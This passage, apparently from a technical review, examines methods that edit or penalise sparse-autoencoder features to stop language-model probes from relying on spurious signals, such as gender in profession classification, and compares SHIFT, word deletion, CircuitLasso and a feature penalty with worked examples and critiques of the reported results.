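Deleting the same number of random SAE features changed almost nothing, which shows that deletion alone does not help. But this is a weak control. If the researchers drew from all the features, most of their picks would rarely or never be active on a biography. A random draw from the 67 influential features would have been a harder test of human judgement.

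The neuron skyline is more informative because it does much worse than SHIFT despite using gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't use. On Gemma, it lowers worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict profession, so removing them hurts both. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

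Comparison with the feature skyline suggests that the researchers' judgement worked about as well as gender labels for selecting features. On Pythia, the two methods have the same profession accuracy. SHIFT's higher worst-group accuracy there, 76.0% to 62.9%, is not good evidence that people choose better than labels do, because the skyline's three Pythia figures are inconsistent. With four equal groups, a worst group at 62.9% would require another group to score above 100%, so either one of the figures is probably wrong or the groups were not quite equal. On Gemma, the skyline is ahead by 4.8 points in profession accuracy and 6.7 points in worst-group accuracy.

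Concept bottleneck probing approaches the problem from the other side. The developer names the intended signal and gives the classifier nothing else to work with. Marks and colleagues adapted the method from classifiers for images and text. They chose 20 keywords, ten for nursing and medicine, such as "triage" and "clinic", and ten for academia, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". For each keyword they took the language model's vector and subtracted the average of all 20, which gave a concept vector $\mathbf{c}_i$. They then described each biography by its 20 cosine similarities,

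$$z_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_i\rVert},$$

and trained a logistic regression on these numbers with the ambiguous labels.

On Pythia, this classifier is still 20 points more accurate on people who fit the old correlation. The vector for a word such as "nurse" may contain some gender information, in which case a bottleneck made of such words doesn't keep gender out. On Gemma, the gap almost vanishes, and concept bottleneck probing does far better than SHIFT does without retraining, though it is still about six points behind retrained SHIFT in the worst group. Concept bottleneck probing doesn't require an SAE or anyone to interpret features. However, a developer has to be able to list words for the intended signal, which is easy for professions and harder for a quality such as helpfulness.

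### What can survive a deletion

A gender score near 50% means that the classifier's output does not track gender, though the vectors it reads may still encode gender. For Pythia, the original classifier has a gender score of 87.4% and the oracle has one of 49.4%, even though both read the same unedited vectors. A new gender probe trained on those vectors would get the same result in both cases.

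A small constructed example shows how far apart the different measures can be. Let the profession direction be $\mathbf{d}_n = (1, 0)$ and the gender direction $\mathbf{d}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and they overlap, since their dot product is 0.6. In the training data, both signals are active with strength 1 for every nurse and absent for every professor. A female nurse then has the vector

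$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_n + \mathbf{d}_g = (1.6,\ 0.8),$$

and a male professor has the vector $(0, 0)$.

The classifier should give nurses a score of 1 and professors a score of 0, and it predicts "nurse" above 0.5. Many weight vectors achieve this on the training data. Suppose that training finds the smallest, as gradient descent from zero does with a squared-error loss. It points in the same direction as $\mathbf{x}$:

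$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2} = \frac{(1.6,\ 0.8)}{3.2} = (0.5,\ 0.25).$$

The profession signal adds $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n = 0.5$ to a female nurse's score, and the gender signal adds $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_g = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. A male nurse has only the profession signal and a female professor has only the gender signal, so both score 0.5 and the classifier cannot distinguish them.

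Now suppose that a developer deletes the SAE's gender features, but that these account for only 70% of the gender activation. The rest might sit in the SAE error or in features that nobody flagged. A female nurse's vector becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{d}_n + 0.3\,\mathbf{d}_g = (1.18,\ 0.24).$$

Refitting the classifier to these edited vectors gives $\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{x}'/1.45 \approx (0.81,\ 0.17)$. Profession now contributes about 0.81 and gender about 0.19.

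| Classifier | Profession's contribution | Gender's contribution | Female nurse's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% of gender deleted, old weights | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 70% of gender deleted, refitted | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| All of gender deleted, old weights | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All of gender deleted, refitted | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Even a perfect deletion creates a problem if the weights stay the same, because every nurse's score falls to the threshold. The Gemma classifier may have had a milder version of this problem before retraining.

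Deleting 70% of the gender signal and refitting the weights does not stop the classifier from using gender, even though it then gets the best possible result in every column of Marks and colleagues' table. A male nurse scores 0.81 and a female professor 0.19. The classifier gets all four groups right, with 100% profession accuracy and 50% agreement with gender. But if a biography gives only half the usual evidence of being a nurse, a man scores 0.41 and a woman 0.59. Gender can also be recovered perfectly from the edited vector, because its second coordinate is 0.24 for every woman and 0 for every man, whatever their profession.

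More generally, if a fraction $r$ of the gender activation survives, the refitted classifier takes

$$\frac{r\,(r + 0.6)}{1 + 1.2\,r + r^2}$$

of a female nurse's score from gender. At $r = 0.1$ this is about 0.06. The overlap between the two directions makes matters worse. If they were perpendicular, 30% of the gender activation would supply only about 0.08 of the score instead of 0.19.

The example has no noise and only two dimensions, so its numbers do not apply to a language model. Muhamed and colleagues provide a real case of incomplete deletion. When they cut their general SAEs to an eighth of their features and deleted the gender features that remained, the classifier's output still agreed with gender 68.2% of the time. Retraining did not help, as agreement with gender rose slightly to 68.8% and profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.0%. Retraining repairs a classifier when the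 deletion removes nearly all of the unwanted signal, but it does not discourage the classifier from using whatever signal remains.

### Deleting words instead

The biographies may be too easy a test for SHIFT. Researchers who reran the Pythia experiment argue that the gender signal in these texts comes mostly from a few individual words, and that a developer can get the same results without an SAE.

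They first split the 55 deleted features into the ten from the SAE for the initial token vectors and the 45 from the SAEs deeper in the network. An initial token vector depends on the token but not its context, so a feature at this stage can do little more than detect particular words. Deleting only these ten worked almost as well as deleting all 55. Deleting only the other 45 gave similar average accuracy but much lower worst-group accuracy.

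The critics then removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the ambiguous set, without using SAEs.

| What the developer deletes | Layer the probe reads | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 features | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 initial-token features | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 deeper features | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
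| All 55 features, then retraining | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words | 4 | 86.5 | not given |

Word deletion with a probe on layer 1 slightly outperforms the full SHIFT procedure. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, word deletion reaches only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. A developer with only ambiguous data would need a reason to prefer layer 1. Still, the comparison shows that a good classifier for this task doesn't require feature editing.

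With a different language model, the critics went further and trained the probe on the initial token vectors, averaged over the biography. Such a probe is a word-count classifier in disguise. If token $k$ has the initial vector $\mathbf{e}_k$ and appears $n_k$ times in a biography of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{T}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_k) + c.$$

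This probe gives each token a fixed weight and ignores word order. After the critics removed the gendered words, it reached 92.7% on the balanced set, although it had trained only on ambiguous data. The same kind of probe, trained on balanced data with no words removed, reached 89%. The critics note that the 92.7% comes from a single random seed. The result still shows that a probe can tell professors from nurses without any of the language model's processing.

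Deleting words does not remove every clue to gender from the biographies either. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender about two-thirds of the time after a more thorough scrubbing that also removed first names. The remaining clues are apparently weak enough that a probe trained on the scrubbed text relies mostly on profession. The clues that remain after SHIFT may also be that weak.

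The critics argue that a task this simple cannot show whether SHIFT is a good method. They would like to see it improve classifiers that depend on concepts the model must infer from context, such as a deception detector. They also suggest using it on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, to stop these models from rewarding flattery. In each case, they want SHIFT compared with simpler methods such as deleting words, because SAEs take a lot of compute to train.

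### The reply from SHIFT's lead author

SHIFT's lead author agreed with the main criticism, that one can match SHIFT's performance on the biographies using the same resources. In his reply, he distinguished between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler alternatives.

He thinks the experiment was still informative about whether SHIFT works as intended. The deletions could have left enough gender information for a retrained classifier to learn the same rule as before, but this did not happen. He accepts that the word-deletion result refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler alternatives on this task. He added that people often underrate the importance of such comparisons.

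He also expected others to defend SHIFT by arguing that word deletion happens to work on the biographies but will clearly fail on harder tasks, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He called the second half of this argument shaky, because SHIFT may work on the biographies only because it amounts to deleting gendered words. If so, it could be expected to fail wherever word deletion fails.

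He said he was unsure and that only experiments could settle the question. He saw the existing results as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. He pointed to the Pythia results without the initial-token features, the Gemma results, and an experiment from a later automated benchmark. He proposed comparing SHIFT with word deletion on other data and suggested a task with Amazon reviews.

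His caution about Gemma seems right. SHIFT worked on Gemma without deleting anything from the initial token vectors, so it does not need an SAE there. But a feature in a later layer can also respond to just the word "she". The critics did not try word deletion on Gemma, but they expect their argument to hold there because it is about the dataset.

His last point, which he called minor, was that SHIFT can reveal an unwanted signal that nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion works only if the developer already knows which signal to remove. This difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy. A developer who had never considered gender would not think to delete pronouns, but would find many pronoun features among the 67.

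The biographies experiment did not test this advantage, because the researchers who read the features had built the gender correlation into the data themselves. A fair test would use people who don't know what the unwanted signal is. Developers can also find signals carried by single words more easily by training a word-count classifier on the same ambiguous data and reading the words with the largest weights. For the biographies, "she" and "he" would probably be near the top. SHIFT would be much more useful for an unexpected signal that no single word reveals.

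### Later experiments on the same biographies

Later work has improved parts of SHIFT but has not answered the objection. Muhamed and colleagues' Specialized SAEs raised worst-group accuracy on Pythia by 12.5 points before retraining. After retraining, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points (89.5%, compared with 89.0% for general SAEs).

They attribute the improvement to better coverage of the subject. With the specialised SAEs, 908 features were active above a small activation threshold, compared with 602 with the general ones. However, they used gender labels to choose the features, so their experiment does not test human judgement. Their main comparison also leaves out word deletion.

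Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, concentrated on the cost of finding the features. SHIFT has to run the language model forwards and backwards to estimate effects in every layer. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model forwards once to record the SAE activations $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ at a single layer, then fits a sparse regression that predicts the label from them:

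$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \ell\big(y,\ \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\big) + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1.$$

The penalty on the right pushes most of the coefficients in $\mathbf{a}$ to zero. The researchers rank the features by the size of their coefficients, identify by hand those related to gender, and delete them. As in SHIFT, they can then retrain the classifier.

| Language model | SHIFT: seconds | CircuitLasso: seconds | SHIFT: features selected | CircuitLasso: features selected |
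|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257.6 | 36.5 | 49 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371.2 | 47.2 | 65 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908.4 | 107.4 | 71 | 59 |

CircuitLasso is seven to eight times as fast before retraining. These times exclude the time a person needs to interpret the features. At this scale, a person could easily take longer to read 50 features than either method takes to find them, so the speedup would matter most with larger models or many classifiers.

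A sparse regression could also hide an unwanted feature. Suppose that a profession feature and a gender feature are active on exactly the same training biographies, but the profession feature is twice as active. The regression can produce the same score with half as large a coefficient on the profession feature, so the penalty favours using that feature alone and giving the gender feature a coefficient of zero. The person reading the list would then never see the gender feature, and a retrained classifier could still use it. SHIFT's ranking has less of this problem because it estimates each feature's effect on an existing classifier. CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT on the biographies, so it evidently did not miss much there.

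Yin and colleagues report very similar worst-group accuracies for SHIFT and CircuitLasso on the three models, especially the larger ones. Both methods include retraining in this comparison.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

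Yin and colleagues probably copied their SHIFT figures for Pythia from Marks and colleagues, because the figures match exactly even though the number of selected features differs. Their SHIFT figures for Gemma-2-2B differ slightly from the original ones and appear to come from a new run. They replicate the original result fairly closely, with 92.4% in the worst group after retraining compared with 92.9% in the original.

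On Pythia, at least, Yin and colleagues' gender column must measure the classifiers' outputs, although they describe it as measuring how predictable gender is from the representation. Its values there are the same as in the original paper, and they differ greatly between the original classifier and the oracle, even though both read the same vectors. The column is therefore no evidence that CircuitLasso removes gender from the vectors.

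CircuitLasso also lacks the advantage that SHIFT's lead author claimed over word deletion, because its users look for features related to gender and so have to know the unwanted signal in advance. Yin and colleagues' main comparison does not include word deletion, and their experiment uses the same professions and correlation as before.

On Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing, which uses 20 keywords and no SAE, matches CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy and beats SHIFT's. Concept bottleneck probing and CircuitLasso also score above the oracle, so a better method would have little room to stand out. On Pythia, retrained classifiers based on CircuitLasso, general SAEs and Specialized SAEs have worst-group accuracies of 88.7%, 89.0% and 89.5%, respectively. Word deletion falls within that range, at 89.2%.

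## Penalising features during training: toxicity, preference and diagnosis classifiers

Wu and colleagues delete the unwanted features and also penalise the classifier for aligning its weights with them, because the classifier can still use any unwanted signal that survives deletion. They identify the unwanted features by having GPT-4o-mini rate each feature's relevance to the task against a written rubric.

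### How the penalty works

Let $U$ be the list of unwanted features. For each text, the method subtracts these features from the frozen representation:

$$\mathbf{x}^+ = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in U} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

It then fits a logistic regression with weights $\mathbf{w}$ to the edited vectors by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}^+) + \beta \sum_{i \in U} |\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i|.$$

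The left-hand term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, which is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The right-hand term is the feature penalty. If the weights have dot products of 0.5, -0.2 and 0.1 with three unwanted directions and $\beta$ is 3, the penalty is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. The term uses absolute values, so it penalises using a feature as evidence against a class as much as using it as evidence for the class.

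During training, the penalty on each unwanted feature pushes the weights along that feature's direction with a force of $\beta$, regardless of the dot product's size. Small dot products therefore tend to go to zero, much as the sparsity penalty in an SAE sets weak activations to zero.

The score of an edited vector shows how deletion and the penalty interact:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}^+ = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in U} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

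If the penalty is strong enough to bring every dot product to zero, the sum is also zero and the deletion no longer affects the score. Deletion removes only the part of a signal that the SAE captures in $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, but the penalty also stops the score from depending on anything in the SAE error that lies along $\mathbf{v}_i$, because the weights are perpendicular to that direction. This could matter a lot here, because the SAE error remained large even after fine-tuning.

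Wu and colleagues expect the penalty to also work on unlisted unwanted features that are similar in meaning to a listed one, because these point in a similar direction. This protection is only partial. If an unlisted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a listed one, weights perpendicular to the listed direction can still have a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with the unlisted one. The penalty doesn't affect an unlisted clue that points in an unrelated direction, as the name of a women's college might.

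### Why not penalise correlation

Older fairness methods penalise the covariance between an unwanted feature and the classifier's predictions. In the notation used here, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_n) - \bar{f}_i\big)\, \hat{y}_n,$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation and $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction for text $n$. This covers indirect influence too. If a hiring classifier infers gender from first names, its predictions vary with gender and the penalty applies.

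Wu and colleagues reject this option because SAE features are active too rarely. One needs $(1.96/0.1)^2 \approx 384$ texts where a feature is active to estimate its average activation on such texts to within a tenth of its standard deviation, with 95% confidence. If the feature is active in 1% of texts, that takes about 38,400 texts in total, and many labelled datasets have only a few thousand. The feature penalty doesn't need this estimate because it depends only on the weights and the SAE's fixed directions.

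Neither the activations nor the predictions require labels, so a developer could estimate the covariance on unlabelled text, which is usually much easier to get. This makes the sample size a weaker objection than it seems. The researchers trained their SAE on about 711,000 unlabelled queries, in which a feature with a frequency of 1% would be active about 7,000 times, although those queries are not a sample from any one of the three tasks.

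A more basic problem with a covariance penalty is that, when the training data are ambiguous, it cannot distinguish a classifier that relies on nursing words from one that relies on pronouns. In the ambiguous biographies, correct predictions of profession also match gender. If half the subjects are nurses and the gender feature has an activation of 1 for women and 0 for men, its covariance with correct predictions is 0.25 for both classifiers. Either classifier can reduce the penalty only by misclassifying training examples. A penalty on the weights can distinguish between the two even though their outputs are identical.

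### When the SAE's direction is slightly wrong

The constructed example from the discussion of SHIFT shows what penalising a feature during training can achieve. The profession direction is $\mathbf{d}_n = (1, 0)$, the gender direction is $\mathbf{d}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a female nurse has the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$. After ordinary training, profession and gender each contribute 0.5 to her score of 1.

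Suppose we leave the vectors unedited and use only the penalty, strong enough to force $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0$. If the SAE has found the gender direction exactly, so that $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the only weights that satisfy this condition and still give a female nurse a score of 1 are $\mathbf{w} = (1, -0.75)$. Profession then contributes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n = 1$ and gender contributes $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Other weights also fit the ambiguous training labels perfectly, but only these make the penalty zero, so with a squared-error loss and no noise, any positive $\beta$ selects them, however small.

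Suppose instead that the SAE's direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine similarity with the gender direction is 0.96, which would look like a close match. The weights must now be $(1.875, -2.5)$. Profession contributes 1.875 and gender contributes $1.125 - 2 = -0.875$, so being a woman strongly lowers the classifier's score for nurse.

The reason is that the SAE's direction contains some of the profession signal. Any direction in this example can be written as $\mathbf{v} = a\,\mathbf{d}_n + b\,\mathbf{d}_g$, and weights perpendicular to it give the two signals

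$$\text{profession: } \frac{b}{b-a}, \qquad \text{gender: } \frac{-a}{b-a}.$$

For $(0.8, 0.6)$, $a$ is 0.35 and $b$ is 0.75. The penalty prevents the classifier from using this mixture by making gender's contribution to it cancel out profession's. If the SAE's direction has a negative $a$ instead, gender keeps some of its original influence.

| Direction penalised | Cosine similarity with gender | Profession's contribution | Gender's contribution | Length of the weight vector |
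|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the exact direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| (0.8, 0.6), leaning towards profession | 0.96 | 1.875 | -0.875 | 3.13 |
| (0.28, 0.96), leaning away from profession | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

Accuracy would not reveal the reversal. A male nurse scores 1.875, a female nurse 1, a male professor 0 and a female professor -0.875, so the classifier gets all four groups right and its predictions agree with gender exactly half the time. The problem appears in less clear-cut cases. When a biography gives only half the usual evidence of being a nurse, a man scores 0.94 and a woman 0.06. The weight vector is also more than five times as long as it is without the penalty, so random variation in the vectors can change the scores more than five times as much.

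Deleting the feature as well would not help, because weights perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ give the same score either way. A weaker penalty might help with noisy data, since it would let the weights keep some alignment with $\mathbf{v}$ where that improves the fit.

Tilted directions are a realistic worry because SAEs tend to merge concepts that occur together. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes how SAEs often learn shortcut features from such co-occurrences. It proposes replacing some tokens in the SAE's training text with a placeholder before the language model processes that text. This makes it harder for the SAE to rely on words that tend to appear together.

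### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the full method, deletion plus penalty, on classifiers that read layer 16 of Mistral-7B-Instruct:

- **Toxicity detection.** The classifier flags chatbot queries with a harmful intention. Its training data come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and its test data are 2,853 real user queries from ToxicChat, which people have labelled.
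- **Reply preference.** The classifier predicts which of two chatbot conversations people prefer. It trains on the part of HH-RLHF about helpfulness, and the test uses 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score replies.
- **Disease diagnosis.** The classifier distinguishes pneumonia from upper respiratory tract infection in conversations between patients and doctors. Training and test data both come from Dxy, which has 529 conversations in all.

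The toxicity task is the most similar of the three to the ambiguous biographies. In one subset of HH-RLHF, people tried to lead the chatbot towards harmful topics, and in another they asked for ordinary help. The researchers labelled every query from the harmful subset toxic and every query from the helpful subset safe. Any difference between the subsets in style, length or subject therefore predicts the label, and training does not favour harmful intent over these other differences. When Marks and colleagues defended their extreme test case, they had in mind tasks like this one, where each class comes from a different source. Testing on ToxicChat shows whether the learned rule works on queries from elsewhere.

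The comparison methods include prompting Mistral-7B for an answer, with and without step-by-step analysis. The others are general ways to keep a trained classifier from overfitting. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out training data stops improving. Weight regularisation penalises long weight vectors. Label smoothing trains on softened labels, such as 0.95 instead of 1. Spectral regularisation penalises the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input.

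| Method | Toxicity | Preference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 29.01 ± 0.33 | 59.03 ± 0.39 | 52.43 ± 1.85 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 33.74 ± 1.07 | 60.82 ± 0.23 | 49.08 ± 0.70 |
| No regularisation | 40.81 ± 2.79 | 67.26 ± 0.96 | 61.93 ± 5.77 |
| Early stopping | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
| Weight regularisation | 42.68 ± 2.30 | 69.20 ± 0.99 | 63.93 ± 2.33 |
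| Label smoothing | 40.44 ± 1.26 | 69.02 ± 0.99 | 65.15 ± 3.61 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 64.21 ± 3.81 |
| Deletion without penalty | 40.78 ± 2.50 | 67.54 ± 1.26 | 64.14 ± 4.15 |
| Deletion and penalty, general SAE | 49.45 ± 0.67 | 70.90 ± 0.19 | 63.33 ± 9.16 |
| Deletion and penalty, fine-tuned SAE | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

The figures are F1 scores in percent, given as the mean and standard deviation over six training runs. For preference, F1 equals accuracy. The full method scores highest on every task, ahead of the best competitor by 5.59 points on toxicity, 0.97 on preference and 3.03 on diagnosis.

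The toxicity result is the most convincing because the method's lead is several times the spread between runs. On diagnosis, the lead is only half the standard deviation of the method's runs, so it could easily be due to chance. On preference, the runs agree closely, but the lead of 0.97 points amounts to about 29 of the 2,985 pairs.

The choice of $\beta$ could also explain part of the small lead on preference. The score of 72.44 comes from $\beta = 3$, the best of the values the researchers compared. Scores stayed near this peak for $\beta$ between 0.75 and 6. Over a wider range they were at least 70, which beats early stopping but not necessarily spectral regularisation at 71.47. A developer without RewardBench labels would have to choose $\beta$ another way. The comparison across layers is more reassuring, because the full method beat early stopping at all four layers tested.

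The poor results from prompting reflect the model as well as the approach. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and a newer model might do much better with the same instructions.

### Why accuracy misleads on ToxicChat

Comparing accuracy instead of F1 makes prompting look far better. On ToxicChat, step-by-step prompting is 89.40% accurate, while the full method is 75.62% accurate. Wu and colleagues put more weight on F1 because, by their figures, only 7.33% of the queries are toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore be 92.67% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

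However, the reported scores do not fit a toxic share of 7.33%. Let $T$ be the percentage of all queries that are toxic and correctly flagged, and let $E$ be the percentage that the classifier gets wrong. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E}.$$

An accuracy of 75.62% means that the classifier gets 24.38% of the queries wrong, and an F1 of 50.38% then requires it to correctly flag about 12.4% of the queries as toxic. That is impossible if only 7.33% are toxic. The same calculation for early stopping gives 11.6%. The prompting scores are compatible with 7.33%, but they don't show whether that figure is right for the test queries. The 7.33% may describe a larger version of ToxicChat, and the test queries may include a higher proportion of toxic ones. The argument for using F1 would still hold, and so would the ranking of the methods if the researchers scored them all on the same queries.

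By the same calculation, the full method misclassifies about 9 fewer queries in every 100 than early stopping does, with about 8 fewer false alarms and about 1 fewer missed toxic query. These are estimates from averages over several runs. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced false alarms but missed more toxic queries. Since both kinds of error fell, the classifier apparently became better at telling toxic queries from harmless ones.

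### Deletion without the penalty

When Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero but still deleted the unwanted features, nearly all the benefit disappeared. F1 was 0.21 points lower than with early stopping on toxicity, 1.47 lower on preference and 0.98 higher on diagnosis. They conclude that deletion does not remove these features' indirect influence.

In SHIFT, by contrast, deletion alone brought most of the improvement on Pythia. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this, but there are so many that we can only guess which ones matter.

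SHIFT deletes features throughout the network, whereas Wu and colleagues edit a single vector halfway through the model. By that layer, an unwanted signal may have spread to features that nobody listed as unwanted and to the SAE's reconstruction error.

Refitting could then have let the classifier use what was left, as in the constructed example. But refitting can't be the whole explanation, because SHIFT also refits the classifier and gets excellent results. More would also have to be left than in SHIFT, as in Muhamed and colleagues' test, where the SAEs lacked most of their features and retraining didn't help.

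The number of deleted features probably also differs greatly. SHIFT removes a few dozen. Wu and colleagues' broad rubric could flag thousands, although they do not report how many it did. Deleting many features at once probably removes some useful information.

The deletion can also remove too much of the same signal. In their SAE, a feature's activation is the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction, with negative values set to zero. Suppose two listed features, for "she" and "her", share a direction of length one, and the vector has a component of 1 along it. Each feature then has an activation of 1, so the deletion subtracts 2 and leaves a component of -1. Gender is as easy to recover as before, but with the opposite sign. The SAE normally keeps only the 20 most active features, which would limit such overlaps, but the published formula for the deletion omits this restriction.

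Finally, deletion may have worked as intended without improving F1. In the biographies test, the researchers planted one strong unwanted signal and chose test data that would expose it. But nobody knows how much the irrelevant features on their lists harmed the toxicity, preference and diagnosis classifiers. If they did little harm, removing them would make little difference, and the penalty's large effect on toxicity would need another explanation.

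Applying the feature penalty to the ambiguous biographies would help to separate these possibilities, because the unwanted signal in them is known. Training a classifier with the penalty on unedited vectors would also help. Wu and colleagues did not run this test, though they did test deletion without the penalty. Judging by the formula for the score, the penalty alone could produce most of the effect.

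If the problem is the information that remains after deleting a feature from the vector, a developer could instead train the classifier on the SAE activations $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. They could then remove a feature by dropping its column, as with word counts, and the classifier would never receive the SAE error. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers of this kind that reached F1 scores above 80%, averaged over classes. These outperformed classifiers based on the model's own vectors or on word counts, and could detect toxicity in languages absent from their training data.

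*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, however, found that probes on SAE activations still did substantially worse on unfamiliar data than oracle probes on the language model's original vectors. Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error therefore discards useful information too. Dropping a column would also leave indirect clues to what it encoded in the remaining columns.

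### Meaning or general regularisation

The penalty might improve a classifier even if the meanings of the listed features were irrelevant, because it constrains the weights, and most constraints on weights reduce overfitting to some extent. When the list is long, the penalty starts to resemble an ordinary penalty on the length of $\mathbf{w}$.

A rough calculation shows why. The vectors in Mistral-7B have 4,096 dimensions. If the unwanted directions were random, the absolute cosine similarity between $\mathbf{w}$ and each of them would average about

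$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \cdot 4096}} \approx 0.0125.$$

With 10,000 such directions, the penalty would be about $125\beta$ times the length of $\mathbf{w}$, almost regardless of where $\mathbf{w}$ points. Real SAE directions are not random, so the actual penalty is lower for some directions of $\mathbf{w}$ than for others. But the longer and more varied the list, the more it acts as a penalty on the overall size of $\mathbf{w}$.

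The comparison with weight regularisation is meant to address this concern, and the full method scores 7.7 points higher on toxicity and 3.2 higher on preference. However, the two penalties may not have been comparable in strength. Wu and colleagues tried strengths of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for weight regularisation, whereas their feature penalty uses a $\beta$ of 3 and sums the dot products over the entire list.

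The spectral regularisation results are another reason to suspect that tuning matters. A two-class logistic regression has a single weight vector, and the spectral norm of a single vector is its length. If the comparison classifiers had this form, weight regularisation and spectral regularisation penalised the same quantity and differed only in details such as the strength of the penalty. Yet spectral regularisation scored about two points higher on both toxicity and preference. Better tuning of an ordinary length penalty could plausibly close the remaining 0.97-point gap on preference, but it is less likely to close the 5.59-point gap on toxicity.

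The most direct check would be to penalise an equal number of randomly chosen SAE features. If F1 rose by just as much, the meaning of the features would not explain the gain. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this control. GPT-4o-mini's judgements might well have caused the improvement on toxicity, but the published comparisons can't separate their effect from that of constraining the weights.

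*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, while restricting which SAE features the training could add. It compared this method with a generic penalty that keeps the model's vectors close to the original ones and needs no SAE. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, both methods transferred equally well to other datasets. The setting is different because fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the result shows that an SAE-based penalty can improve a model without being better than a simpler penalty.

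The same researchers tried other SAE-based penalties. On ordinary ImageNet images, two of these matched the restriction on added features, but their average accuracy was lower on altered versions of the dataset. Penalties that perform similarly on familiar data can therefore differ when the data shift, which is a reason to test a feature penalty and its controls on several shifted datasets.

### Whether the classifier stopped using a named attribute

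Wu and colleagues motivate their method with cases where a developer must exclude specific information, such as hospital names in a diagnosis classifier or legally protected demographic data. They present it as a way to address fairness and privacy as well as generalisation. Their main experiments measure only accuracy and F1. None of the three tasks has a named attribute that the classifier should ignore, so the results can't show whether the method would satisfy a fairness or privacy requirement.

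In keeping with this emphasis, the baselines are general regularisers and prompting, which are reasonable comparisons for a method meant to improve accuracy. A developer who has to exclude gender would want to compare the penalty with methods designed for that purpose, or with deleting words that indicate gender, which worked very well on the biographies.

A direct measurement would take little extra work. For the diagnosis classifier, one could replace the hospital's name in each test conversation and count how many predictions change when the classifier is trained with and without the penalty. One could also report each listed feature's average contribution to the score on unedited vectors, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$. A reduction in these contributions would confirm that the penalty had worked on the SAE's own directions. The replacement test would be more informative,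 because it can also detect influence through unlisted features, the SAE error or a tilted direction.

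## Editing features in image and vision-language models

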